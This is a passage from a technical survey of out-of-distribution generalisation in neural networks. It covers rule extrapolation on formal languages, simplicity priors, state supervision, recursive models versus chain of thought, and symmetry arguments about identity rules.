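Mészáros and colleagues tested rule extrapolation on two regular, two context-free and two context-sensitive languages. They left out the highest level of the Chomsky hierarchy, the recursively enumerable languages, because these require a tape of unlimited length. They compared a linear model, an LSTM, an extended LSTM with a larger memory (xLSTM), Mamba and a transformer, averaging results over five random seeds. Each model always output the most probable next token. For aⁿbⁿ, the training set contained all 128 strings in the language of up to 256 letters.

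The table shows the percentage of completed strings that satisfied the remaining constraint. "Chance" is a model that gives every letter and the end marker equal probability at each step. The last column gives the transformer's score on prompts that can begin a valid string.

| Language and constraint to keep | Chance | Linear | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer | Transformer, valid prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
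| starts with b; even number of a's | 50 | 50 | 86 | 68 | 59 | 45 | 39 |
| bⁿa²ᵐ; even number of a's | 50 | 51 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 7 | 16 |
| aⁿbⁿ; equal counts | 15 | 28 | 38 | 44 | 30 | 66 | 100 |
| nested brackets; [ ] pair and nest | 13 | 0 | 54 | 69 | 64 | 98 | 97 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ; equal counts | 0.3 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 19 | 100 |
| crossing brackets; [ ] pair | 13 | 0 | 100 | 77 | 68 | 98 | 100 |

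On aⁿbⁿ the transformer did best, even though the LSTM and Mamba had a lower test loss (0.019, against 0.022 for the transformer). One would expect this if the loss doesn't determine these completions.

On bⁿa²ᵐ, the LSTM scored 100 percent on broken prompts and the transformer 7 percent. But the transformer also failed on valid prompts, writing an even number of a's only 16 percent of the time, when chance is 47 percent. It hadn't learned the language, so its low score on broken prompts is weak evidence about extrapolation. The standard deviation across runs on valid prompts was 36 percentage points, so most runs must have scored close to zero while a few did much better. Mészáros and colleagues suspect the cause is transformers' known difficulty with parity (whether a count is odd or even). Larger transformers did not do meaningfully better.

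The scores in different rows also measure different abilities. Each broken prompt for bⁿa²ᵐ is a valid prompt with one extra a in front, which changes the parity. A model that ignored the extra a and completed the rest correctly would score 0, so the LSTM must have counted it, though only eight different prompts of this kind exist at the length tested. For the bracket languages, each broken prompt starts with )[ and continues with a fully matched string. A single ] then completes it, so a model that ignored the stray parenthesis would score 100 percent. The transformer's 98 percent on nested brackets is therefore weaker evidence that a model can apply the constraint flexibly than the LSTM's 100 percent on bⁿa²ᵐ.

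### What a score of 66 percent can mean

For aⁿbⁿ, the test prompts are the strings of eight letters that can't be completed to a valid string. There are 251 of them, since only five of the 256 possible strings, from aaaabbbb to aaaaaaaa, are valid beginnings. The 251 prompts are of three kinds:

| Prompt | Number | What would keep the counts equal |
|---|---|---|
| already balanced | 69 | end at once |
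| more a's than b's | 89 | add b's |
| more b's than a's | 93 | add a's |

The linear model always ended the string immediately, which is correct for 69 of the 251 prompts, or 27.5 percent. That is nearly twice the chance level, and Mamba's 30 percent is only slightly higher.

Once a b has appeared, a model could write b's as long as there are more a's than b's, then end the string. This model would be right on every valid prompt and would never write an a after a b. On the broken prompts, it would be right on the first two kinds and wrong on the third, scoring 158 out of 251, or 62.9 percent. The transformer's average was 65.7 percent. The best of the 20 ordinary runs by Reizinger and colleagues, who used the same prompts, scored exactly 62.9 percent. This could be a coincidence, since the published averages don't show which prompts the models got right. Some of the transformers in the later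 experiment probably did add a's where they were needed, because at least one run must have scored 65.7 percent or higher. But a score of about 63 percent is compatible with never balancing a prompt like bbaab.

Several choices in the scoring make the numbers in the larger table hard to interpret:

- Mészáros and colleagues selected the highest rule accuracies. A developer with access only to valid strings couldn't make that selection, because the loss doesn't reveal which model extrapolates best. This may partly explain why their transformer scored 66 percent and the very similar one of Reizinger and colleagues 44 percent, though theirs also had seven layers instead of five.
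- They scored only completions that ended. A model that kept writing until the cut-off at 300 tokens was not penalised for it.
- When they drew each next token at random from the model's probabilities, instead of taking the most probable one, the LSTM appeared to do best overall. So the ranking of architectures depends partly on how one generates text from them.

Mészáros and colleagues also gave a questionnaire to 14 people, who saw three example strings per language and then completed a few short prompts. The people matched the number of a's and b's on 42 percent of the aⁿbⁿ prompts, and kept the number of a's even on 65 percent of the prompts for the language of strings that start with b. Both rates are below the best network's, but the sample is tiny and the people had far fewer examples than the networks. Mészáros and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from the questionnaire.

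*Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Neptune, 2025), a later commentary on this work, reports that "most models still obey" the counting rule on such prompts. This overstates the result for aⁿbⁿ, where only the transformer obeyed the rule on more than half of the prompts.

### Ordinary training runs that end in different rules

No one seems to have directly replicated the six-language experiment yet. In the closest later work, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid training string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every invalid one failed both conditions. The test strings had equal numbers but were badly nested, as in )(. A model that had learned to compare counts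 would classify them as valid, and one that had learned nesting would classify them as invalid.

All 270 models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings. On the test strings, one cluster of models followed the counting rule almost perfectly and another mostly followed the nesting rule. A small third cluster classified each test string by its first bracket alone. These models did not rely on that shortcut for familiar strings, where it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learned the shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

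Models with one layer never learned nesting. Those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the random seed. Weight decay, a standard way to push models toward simplicity by shrinking their weights during training, made counting more common in models with one or three layers and nesting more common in models with two.

These models classify strings rather than complete them, but ordinary training was enough to make them follow different rules. Reizinger and colleagues needed an extra loss term to produce their most extreme differences. Because the models form clusters, an average over seeds can be misleading. An average of 66 percent could come from five similar models, or from some that almost always keep the count and others that rarely do.

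### A Solomonoff-style prior for prompts that cannot occur

Even if the data don't determine how to complete bbaab, we can ask how an ideal learner should complete it. Mészáros and colleagues start from Ray Solomonoff's prediction method, which uses every explanation of a sequence that a computer program could express. Each explanation assigns probabilities to the possible next symbols. The method gives explanation i a starting weight such as 2^(−Kᵢ), where Kᵢ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average of their probabilities.

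If some computable process generates the sequence, the predictions converge to that process's true probabilities with probability 1, whatever positive weights the predictor started with. No computer can carry out the full calculation. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that the guarantee for this ideal predictor does not automatically extend to transformers.

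Solomonoff's predictor takes a single sequence, so using it here would mean joining the training strings and the test prompt. Mészáros and colleagues make two changes to keep them apart. First, the weights depend only on the training set D. They imagine that someone other than the data source wrote the prompt, so the prompt is no evidence about how the source works.

The second change is that each explanation is now a list of conditional distributions, one for every possible prompt. A probability distribution over whole strings wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't specify how to continue a string that has probability zero. The models q₁ and q₂ above define the same distribution over whole strings, but they are different lists. The prediction for the next token x is then

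P(x | prompt, D) = Σᵢ wᵢ(D)·pᵢ(x | prompt), with wᵢ(D) proportional to 2^(−Kᵢ)·pᵢ(D),

where pᵢ(D) is the probability that explanation i gives to the training strings.

The starting weights still matter with unlimited data. Suppose q₁ takes 100 bits and q₂ takes 110, so that q₁ starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of q₂. Both give every training set the same probability, so the ratio is still 1,024 after a billion strings. If the lengths were swapped, q₂ would keep the same advantage. Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't help here, because it covers only sequences that the true process could generate. The programming language used to measure length also matters, because data can't correct a ten-bit advantage that comes from the language alone.

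Mészáros and colleagues argue informally that their predictor would extrapolate rules because it completes prompts according to the simplest explanations that fit. They expect a simple explanation of aⁿbⁿ to keep counting even when the order is already broken. This isn't obvious, because a program would normally need an additional instruction to write a's when a prompt has too many b's. The procedure that scores 62.9 percent has no such instruction and ends the string instead. A preference for short programs could therefore favour a model that is wrong on bbaab. Whether it does depends on the programming language and on how the program represents the two constraints.

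*Solomonoff-like rule extrapolation in a simple programmin language*, an undated web note, proposes a direct test of this. It compares the training objective to a software contract that guarantees correct output for valid inputs and leaves the behaviour on all others open. The test would sample many programs, written in a very simple language, that provably satisfy the contract for aⁿbⁿ, and measure how often each one keeps at least one constraint on invalid prompts. The note hypothesises that shorter programs will do this more often, and that an average of the programs, weighted by 2^(−length), will make predictions similar to those of a trained transformer. It reports no results for either hypothesis.

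### The order in which a transformer learns the constraints

Mészáros and colleagues' evidence for a simplicity bias in real models comes from one transformer learning aⁿbⁿ. At several points in training, they computed the probability the model gave to every eight-letter string of a's and b's. At first the probabilities were roughly even. By the 600th pass through the training set, strings with all a's before all b's had gained probability, whether or not the counts matched. Near the end of training, almost all the probability was on aaaabbbb. The researchers argue that the order constraint is simpler than the full rule, and that their ideal learner would also pick up the order constraint first.

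The figure shows that this transformer learned the order before the count. It is weaker evidence for a preference for short programs, partly because it comes from a single seed and nobody measured the program lengths. Gradient descent might also learn the order first simply because almost every token in a training string provides evidence about the order, whereas the count determines only when the string should end.

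The match with the ideal learner is also loose. That learner updates its predictions as it receives new strings, while the transformer saw the same 128 strings repeatedly. The LSTM favoured ordered strings for a shorter phase than the transformer did. Mamba gave them the most probability before any training, so its initial preference can't be a result of learning the simpler constraint first. All of these measurements cover only the probabilities that models assign to whole strings, so they don't show how a model would complete a prompt like bbaab. q₁ and q₂ complete that prompt differently even though they agree on the probability of every whole string.

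## Learning single steps instead of whole sequences

A string can be new even though every step needed to process it is familiar. For example, a machine with two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", can check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 0s by reading one symbol at a time. Two states and two symbols make four possible steps, which are enough to process a string of any length. A learner that has all four steps right and applies them without error is therefore right on every string, including strings that had no chance of appearing in training.

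### Training on the states of an automaton

*Understanding Robust Generalization in Learning Regular Languages* (Dan, Bastani and Roth, 2022) uses this idea to compare two kinds of training data. End-to-end training uses strings labeled by whether they belong to a regular language. State supervision adds the sequence of states that a finite-state machine for the language passes through as it reads each string. A learner can then learn two small functions, one that maps a state and a symbol to the next state, and one that determines whether the machine accepts a string that ends in a given state.

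The training strings come from a random walk on the machine. In state s, the next symbol is σ with probability P(σ|s). The test strings come from the same machine with different probabilities Q(σ|s).

A modest change in these probabilities can make the distribution over strings almost entirely different. Suppose each symbol is 0 with probability 0.5 in training and 0.6 at test. The total variation distance between the two distributions over strings is about 0.69 for strings of 100 symbols and above 0.99 for strings of 1,000. But the distance between the distributions over steps (a state together with the symbol read there) stays at about 0.1, however long the strings are. In general, a string determines the step at each position, so the distribution over steps at a position can't shift more than the distribution over strings.

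Dan and colleagues prove a worst-case bound for each kind of training. Let all strings have length T, let |S| be the number of states, and let ε be the largest change in the next-symbol distribution in any state (here the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance). For end-to-end training,

test error ≤ training error + 2T|S|^(T+1)·ε,

and for a learner that composes learned steps,

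test error ≤ sum of the training errors of the T steps and the final verdict + 2T²ε.

These bounds don't establish an advantage for learning steps. With two states and T = 20, the factor in front of ε is about 84 million in the first bound and 800 in the second, but the first factor is exponential only because the proof is loose. If we replace the training probabilities with the test probabilities one position at a time, each replacement changes the distribution over strings by at most ε, so the first bound also holds with Tε as its last term. That is 20ε, which is smaller than the 800ε for learned steps.

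The four steps of the odd-number rule give the better argument for learning single steps. If every pair of state and symbol occurs in training and the learner gets each one right, the test error is zero for any Q and any length. The guarantee for end-to-end training gives no useful bound once Tε reaches 1. But small errors per step add up. If each step independently goes wrong once in a thousand times, about 63 percent of runs of 1,000 steps contain an error. *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* reports this kind of propagation in language models that evaluate deeply nested logical expressions.

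Dan and colleagues trained small LSTMs on 3,200 strings. During training, they gave the LSTM the extra task of predicting the machine's current state from the LSTM's hidden state after each symbol, rather than building a classifier out of learned steps. At test time the LSTM received only the string. Every model was perfect on familiar strings. On shifted strings, which were longer on average, state supervision raised accuracy from 66.1 to 98.7 percent for the rule that the number of 0s is a multiple of 3, from 64.6 to 97.6 percent for multiples of 4, and from 65.2 to 93.0 percent for multiples of 5.

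The end-to-end scores overstate accuracy on shifted strings, because only the strings in the language were shifted and these made up half of the test set. If the end-to-end model got all the unshifted strings right, 66 percent overall means about 32 percent on the shifted ones. More data of the same kind did not fix this on the odd-number rule, where accuracy levelled off at around 66 percent from 2,800 training examples onwards. Training the network to predict the number of 0s so far, which requires no knowledge of the machine, raised accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points.

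Dan and colleagues also estimated the actual shifts from samples and used these estimates in place of the worst-case terms. With state supervision, the resulting bound was close to the measured accuracy, but the end-to-end network did much better than its bound. They suspect that this network had learned some of the machine's structure.

The argument requires a finite number of different steps. For aⁿbⁿ, the natural state is the number of a's not yet matched by a b. If training covers n only up to 25, the state "26 unmatched" is new, and so are the steps into and out of it. They count as steps seen in training only if we describe the step as "add one to the counter", which already assumes that the learner treats all counts alike.

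*A Theory for Length Generalization in Learning to Reason* (2024) gives a general condition for reasoning problems. Suppose that the elements a step combines are never more than R positions apart, and that each element has finitely many possible values. Then a function of a window of 4R + 1 neighbouring positions can determine what to combine next, and a learner that gets this function and the combining step right can solve problems of any length. Written addition in the usual layout fails the condition, because the digits to be added lie further apart in longer numbers. Interleaving the digits of the two numbers would keep them close together. The number of possible windows is finite but can be large. With ten symbols and R = 2, there are a billion. In an earlier paper, *Conditions for Length Generalization in Learning Reasoning Skills* (2023), none of the experiments with unbounded R generalised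 to longer problems.

### Familiar steps inside an unfamiliar network state

A network may fail at a step it practiced in training if its hidden state is unlike those it reached during training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) attributes the failures of recurrent models on long inputs to such unfamiliar states. Starting the training sequences from the final states of other sequences fixed the problem within 100 training steps, about 0.02 percent of the original training.

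In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a transformer that applies the same block of layers repeatedly. The model must track five objects in five boxes while each move either swaps two of them or does nothing. They trained iteration k of the block to predict the contents of the boxes after k moves. After training on at most 32 moves, the model got all five boxes right in 95.5 percent of sequences of 512 moves. When trained instead to write intermediate steps before its answer, called a *chain of thought* (CoT), the same pretrained model got 0.8 percent, which is no better than guessing among the 120 possible arrangements.

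Both of these models learned from the state after every move, so having the right labels was not enough. The looped model also needed its internal vectors rescaled to a fixed size after each iteration. On a related task, Wang and colleagues found that it failed before 2.2 times the training length without rescaling, but worked to at least 16 times with it. When they trained on final answers instead of states, accuracy at 16 times the training length was between 15 and 36 percent, where guessing gives 20. The first k moves of a problem are themselves a shorter problem, so they could partly replace the state labels by using the model's own answers to these shorter problems as targets. This gave 85 percent accuracy.

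In other transformers, state supervision has added much less. In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) trained models on programs of one to four steps and tested them on programs of five to eight. One task was to locate the holes in a sheet of paper that had been folded and punched, and the other was to track labels on a grid as rows and columns shift. They varied state supervision and the position encoding. Absolute encodings give each position its own vector, while rotary encodings represent the distance between tokens.

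| Position encoding | State supervision | Paper folding, longer programs | Grid shifts, longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolute | no | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| absolute | yes | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| rotary | no | 65.1% | 57.5% |
| rotary | yes | 66.7% | 59.8% |

Nearly all of the gain on longer programs came from the position encoding, although the paper's abstract attributes it to state supervision. State supervision did add about 8 points in a larger model.

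### Reading only the current subproblem

Yang and colleagues attribute the trouble with written steps to what the model can read while it writes them. Their models evaluate expressions such as add(sum_of_squares(2, 3), double(4)), with all arithmetic modulo 10. Here 2² + 3² gives 3, doubling 4 gives 8, and the sum is 1. A CoT model writes every intermediate step in one growing sequence, which reaches 100 tokens in this example, and reads everything written so far before each new token.

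*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) introduced recursive models, which use a fresh sequence for each subproblem. When the model reaches double(4), a program opens a new context that contains only double(4). The same network works there, unable to read anything about 2² + 3², until it returns 8. The program then copies only the 8 back to the original context.

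Let x be the complete sequence so far. An *observation function* Π maps x to the part that the model reads before it predicts the next token. Applying Π twice must give the same result as applying it once, so Π(Π(x)) = Π(x). For CoT, Π(x) = x. For the recursive model, Π(x) is the current subproblem and the work done on it so far. Suppose the correct next token f(x) depends only on Π(x), so f(x) = g(Π(x)) for some rule g.

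A predictor h is *invariant* if h(x′) = h(x) whenever x is a training sequence and x′ is any sequence with the same visible part. If h is also right on all training sequences, then for every such x′,

h(x′) = h(x) = g(Π(x)) = g(Π(x′)) = f(x′).

So h stays correct wherever a subproblem from training recurs. A recursive model is invariant by construction. Once it handles double(4) correctly in one training expression, it does so in any other expression, at any depth and after any number of earlier steps. The theorem of Aaronson and colleagues on rules that depend on few features has a similar form, but it requires the learner to find the relevant features, whereas here the designer picks them by choosing Π.

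### Why a shorter shortcut must break invariance

A CoT model is free to ignore everything outside the current subproblem, and would then be invariant too. Yang and colleagues prove that a learner that prefers short descriptions will not do so if a shortcut is available. Let ĝ be the shortest rule that reads only visible parts and fits the training data. Let f̂ be a rule that reads complete sequences, also fits the training data, and has a shorter description than ĝ. Then f̂ is not invariant:

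1. Suppose f̂ were invariant, and take any training sequence x.
2. The visible part Π(x) is itself a sequence, and its own visible part is again Π(x).
3. By invariance, f̂ gives the same answer on Π(x) alone as on x, and that answer is correct.
4. This holds for every training sequence, so f̂ would fit the data even if it read only visible parts.
5. But ĝ is the shortest rule that does this, so f̂ can't be shorter, which contradicts the assumption.

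There must then be a subproblem that f̂ solves in the middle of a training sequence but gets wrong when it stands alone. The only difference is that the surrounding text is missing.

If the training set also contains every visible part as its own sequence, no such f̂ can exist, because it would have to be right on all of them. This suggests a simple but incomplete remedy, since a rule can still be wrong when a familiar subproblem appears in new surroundings. Yang and colleagues also construct a case in which no shorter shortcut exists and the CoT learner still picks a rule that isn't invariant.

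### Almost no advantage on familiar data

Restricting what the model reads makes little difference when training and test sequences come from the same distribution. A CoT transformer can work out from the complete sequence which calls are still open, recover the current subproblem, and apply the recursive model's rule to it. Yang and colleagues prove that this takes only a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters, for an idealised transformer in which each position attends only to its highest-scoring positions. The rule's description therefore grows by at most a constant factor plus a constant, and the description-length bound on the number of examples grows by a similarly small amount.

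They checked this by training both kinds of model on 100 to 300,000 expressions and testing them on new expressions from the same source. Both the recursive model and the CoT model reached nearly perfect accuracy, though the recursive model learned from fewer examples in the middle of this range.

### Evaluating longer expressions

In the main experiment, both models were transformers with 6 layers and about 10 million parameters. The expressions contain one-step functions such as add, named combinations such as sum_of_squares, and recursive functions such as factorial, so a short expression can take many steps to evaluate. The training set included only expressions with complete traces of at most 595 tokens.

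| Trace length, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Recursive model | CoT model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.0 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1.0–1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5–2.0 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2.5–3.0 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3.0–5.0 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| above 5.0 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The CoT model's accuracy falls to about that of guessing a digit. The recursive model also becomes less accurate on very long traces, partly because some of their subproblems need more context than the 115-token maximum in training. Among traces above five times the threshold, accuracy is 85.0 percent for those whose contexts never exceed that maximum. Accumulated errors could explain the remaining failures. The 100-token example above has 11 stretches of work, so a 3,000-token trace has roughly 330. An error rate of one in 2,000 per stretch would cause 15 percent of such traces to fail.

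In a second experiment, training expressions had at most 10 contexts open at once. The recursive model stayed accurate at more than twice that depth, while the CoT model got steadily worse. These test expressions never needed a wider context than the widest in training.

These results are weaker evidence about shortcuts than the large gaps suggest. Both models used learned absolute position encodings, and the CoT model was trained on no trace longer than 595 tokens, so the vectors for much later positions received no useful training. That alone could make the model fail on long traces. The recursive model mostly avoids this problem because each subproblem starts again at position one. Gokul and Meher raised accuracy on longer programs from 2 to 65 percent by changing the position encoding, which makes this a serious alternative explanation.

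The test with the six planted shortcuts is more informative, because most of its test expressions contain the same kinds of subexpressions as the training set. In one version, a subexpression returns a digit z in the trace, and the full expression is z⁴ + y. In training, y is always chosen to make the answer z. If z is 3, for example, z⁴ = 81 reduces to 1, so y is 2. At test, y is drawn afresh. If y is 5, the correct answer is 6, but a model that copies z from the trace answers 3. The CoT model gave the copied digit on 92.7 percent of test expressions and was right on 7.0 percent. The recursive model, which can't read z when it computes the final sum, was right on 87.3 percent.

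In another version, the answer is yes or no, and in training it always depends on whether the answer token's position in the trace is even or odd. The CoT model was right on only 9.7 percent of the test expressions, far below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so it must have been using the position. The recursive model scored 99.7 percent, and its accuracy across all six versions ranged from 86.0 to 99.7 percent.

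### Choosing what to hide

Hiding the rest of the trace removes only the shortcuts that use that part of it. Yang and colleagues left out two kinds of test because the recursive model could fail on them too. In one, the model's context didn't determine which of several values to return. In the other, the context contained a value from which the model could work out the hidden digit, so it could learn the same shortcut as the CoT model.

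The guarantee also doesn't cover new subproblems. The first context of every test expression contains the expression itself, so if the expression is new, the visible part of that context is new too. The guarantee therefore doesn't fully explain the recursive model's success, even in this experiment. The network must also have generalised to new expressions within a single context, and only the ordinary guarantee for familiar distributions applies to that.

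The designer must also choose Π correctly. If Π hides something the answer depends on, no rule that reads only the visible parts can be right. Arithmetic expressions divide obviously into subproblems, and a program supplied the markers that open and close each one. Ordinary text rarely has such markers, and a detail from an early paragraph may matter much later. Π is therefore an inductive bias that the designer supplies rather than something learned from the data.

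Some separate evidence suggests that isolating subproblems helps when the divisions are clear. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026) used one model to find a solvable part of a nested expression and another to replace it with its value. This reduced the drop in accuracy on deeper logic and arithmetic expressions. The results are less encouraging when pretrained models must decide when to call a copy of themselves. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) tested this with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of calls helped on complex tasks but hurt on simple retrieval, and a second level severely reduced performance, partly because the models made redundant calls.

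### Learning the steps from final answers

In most of these experiments, the models were given the intermediate steps. Training on questions and answers alone is easier to arrange. But Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond In-Distribution Success* that it can lead to near-perfect accuracy on familiar tasks and very poor accuracy on new combinations, even with more than ten million examples. Models trained on finer-grained steps did better.

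Outcome-based reinforcement learning can teach a model to work in steps without supplying the steps. The model writes its own steps and receives a reward only if the final answer is right, and training makes rewarded sequences more likely. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied when this produces a step-by-step method that also works on harder problems in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*.

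In their task, the input lists the links of two separate chains, each with n points, in arbitrary order, together with a starting point. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns the reward if that chain contains the starting point. Following the links forward is efficient, but a model that wanders back and forth along the right chain also earns the reward eventually, so the reward alone doesn't determine which method the model learns.

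The theorems are about a one-layer transformer with simplified attention and an idealised form of gradient training. At the start of training, the model must be slightly more likely to step forward than backward. If a share c of the training instances start within a fixed number of steps of the end of their chain, then after a training time of order n²/(cε²), every step the model takes is forward with probability at least 1 − ε, wherever it starts. Any fixed positive share of these easy instances is enough, though reducing it from 10 to 1 percent increases this time bound tenfold. The theorem also requires all other training instances to be much harder, starting at least a fixed fraction of n from the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition is an artefact of their proof, because training also worked in their experiments with instances of intermediate difficulty.

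If every training instance is at least a fixed fraction of n steps from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. This happens because an untrained model often jumps to a distant point, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. Suppose 20 percent of its steps are such jumps and the rest go forward. From two steps away, it reaches the end without a jump 64 percent of the time, so the reward depends strongly on whether it steps forward. From fifty steps away, it does so about once in 70,000 attempts. The model then has close to an even chance of reward whatever it does at any one step, so training barely reinforces stepping forward.

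The learned step carries over to distant starting points because the model has no position information and its initial weights treat all points alike. Finding the link that leaves the current point is the same task whether the end is two steps away or fifty. So this model has a form of invariance built in, much like the recursive model. In the theorem, n is the same in training and at test, and only the number of remaining steps increases.

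Ran-Milo and colleagues then tried two ordinary language models on systems of arithmetic equations, where the difficulty level measures how much reasoning an instance takes. One was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, and the other was pretrained on worked solutions to easier instances of the same task.

| Model | Levels in reinforcement learning | Test level | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
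| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 only | 15 | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 15 | 15 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 10 | 15 | 91.6% |
| Pretrained on easier instances | 20 only | 20 | 43.2% |
| Pretrained on easier instances | 1 to 20 | 20 | 84.8% |
| Pretrained on easier instances | 1 to 17 | 20 | 78.7% |

Training on levels 1 to 10 prepared models for level 15 much better than training on level 15 itself. Easy instances still helped when Ran-Milo and colleagues fixed the number of levels, the share of the hardest level and the training budget, so the gain did not come only from greater variety. But training on very easy instances alone also failed. The theorem allows such training to succeed, so it leaves out something that matters for real models. Nobody has yet worked out the minimum mixture needed.

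Accuracy on familiar inputs is also a poor guide to whether such training has produced a model that works on unfamiliar ones. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) trained looped transformers on final answers with different numbers of iterations. Accuracy on familiar inputs stopped improving after a few iterations, but accuracy on unfamiliar inputs kept rising with more, so a developer who tested only on familiar inputs would have chosen too few.

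## Applying rules to symbols never seen in training

Some rules, such as "copy the input" and "the two letters must match", treat all symbols alike. A learner has such a rule only if it can apply the rule to symbols that never appear in the training examples.

### Marcus's copying task

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained small neural networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 numbers copied every one correctly. A network trained only on the even numbers, which all end in 0, changed the last digit of a string of 1s to 0. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples or the number of hidden units and layers made no difference. In informal testing, adults who saw a five-digit version consistently answered 11111. Marcus grants that the network's answer also fits the training data, so the adults and the network differ in their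 inductive bias.

This happens because backpropagation, the standard way of computing weight updates, changes each weight by the product of the learning rate, an error signal at the receiving unit and the activation of the sending unit. The last input unit is 0 throughout training, so the weights leading out of it keep their random starting values. The error signal at an output unit depends on that unit's own target, so learning to copy the first nine digits does not change the weights that lead directly into the tenth output unit. The tenth unit's target is always 0, so the network learns to output 0 there, and training on more even numbers would only reinforce this.

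People's advantage might come from having handled odd numbers before. To test this, Marcus first trained a network to copy all the numbers and then to reverse the even ones. It still failed to reverse the odd ones, so experience with the last digit in one task did not carry over to another.

In *Relations between Variables* (2003), Marcus describes an exception in which a single unit represents an entire number by its activation x, and a single weight w gives the output w·x. Training on the pair (2, 2) sets w to 1, so the network also copies 7. But this network can't learn arbitrary pairings, such as names with telephone numbers.

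Marcus also cites experiments in which seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to syllables in one pattern, such as "ga na ga" (ABA), and then heard new syllables. The infants looked longer towards the sound when the new syllables followed a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe" (ABB). McClelland and Plaut replied that these findings may be compatible with learning statistical information instead of abstract rules.

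### The symmetry theorem

Marcus's explanation depends on the details of backpropagation. Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, proved a more general result, which Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020) simplified in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*. Let L(D, w) be the rating that a learner gives to an input w after training on a dataset D. Let τ be a transformation of the inputs, and let τ(D) be the dataset with every input transformed and every rating left alone. Suppose that

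1. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), so transforming the training inputs and the test input together makes no difference to the learner, and
2. τ(D) = D, so the transformation doesn't change the dataset.

Then the learner must give w and τ(w) the same rating. The proof is one line:

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

The first step uses the second premise, and the second step uses the first premise. For learners that start from random weights, the result holds for the average rating over many training runs.

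Suppose two-letter words are good if the letters match, as in AA, and bad otherwise, as in AG. The training words contain no Y or Z. Let τ swap Y and Z when either is the second letter. τ leaves every training word unchanged, so the second premise holds. But τ turns YY into YZ, so a learner that satisfies the first premise must give both words the same score, even though YY is good and YZ is bad.

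Adding words with Y and Z to the training set may not help. Suppose it also contains AY and AZ, both rated bad. The transformation turns each into the other, so the dataset stays the same and the conclusion still holds. It would hold even if every letter from A to X appeared before both Y and Z. If the training set contains AY but not AZ, the second premise fails, but the learner then has evidence that words ending in Y are bad, which might lower the score of YY.

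### Which learners satisfy the first premise

A typical network begins by multiplying the input vector w by a weight matrix C, and everything after that depends only on Cw. Suppose the transformation is an invertible matrix T. If the training inputs change from w to Tw, replacing C with CT⁻¹ exactly cancels the change, because CT⁻¹Tw = Cw. The first premise therefore holds if the learner treats C and CT⁻¹ the same.

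Brugiapaglia and colleagues work out when this premise holds. If training finds the unique weights with the lowest loss, it holds for every invertible T. With a penalty on squared weights, T must be orthogonal, meaning it preserves lengths and angles, because otherwise CT⁻¹ could have a different penalty from C. With a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, the premise holds if T only reorders the input coordinates. For gradient descent from random Gaussian weights, T must again be orthogonal. The starting weights C and CT⁻¹ are then equally likely, and each training step preserves the relation between them.

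Whether T is orthogonal depends on how one encodes the letters as vectors. Brugiapaglia and colleagues compared three encodings, each with 26 numbers per letter. They trained networks with one to three hidden layers on the 24 words AA, BB, ..., XX and 48 words with mismatched letters, and repeated the training 40 times.

| Encoding of a letter | Is the swap of Y and Z orthogonal? | Ratings of YY and ZZ compared with YZ and ZY |
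|---|---|---|
| one-hot: a single 1, in a different place for each letter | yes, it exchanges two coordinates | no visible difference |
| random vectors at right angles to each other | yes | no visible difference |
| three 1s in random places | generally not | higher on average, but not fully correct |

The first two results match the theorem. However, the proof for gradient descent doesn't cover the second encoding here, because the networks were trained with Adam, which rescales the update of each weight separately. Tupper and Shahriari had found the same failure with one-hot letters, where YY and ZZ scored about 0.3 and the familiar word AA scored nearly 1.

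In the third encoding, Y may share one of its 1s with B and another with K, so training on B and K also adjusts weights that Y uses. This fits a common view that networks can generalise to new inputs only if those inputs share features with the training inputs.

Overlap can be enough for very good performance. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, gave each symbol a fixed vector of d random Gaussian numbers and trained fully connected networks, which have no attention, to judge whether two symbols were the same. The test used freshly drawn symbols. Four hidden units are enough to compute

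|s₁ + s₂| − ρ·|s₁ − s₂|,

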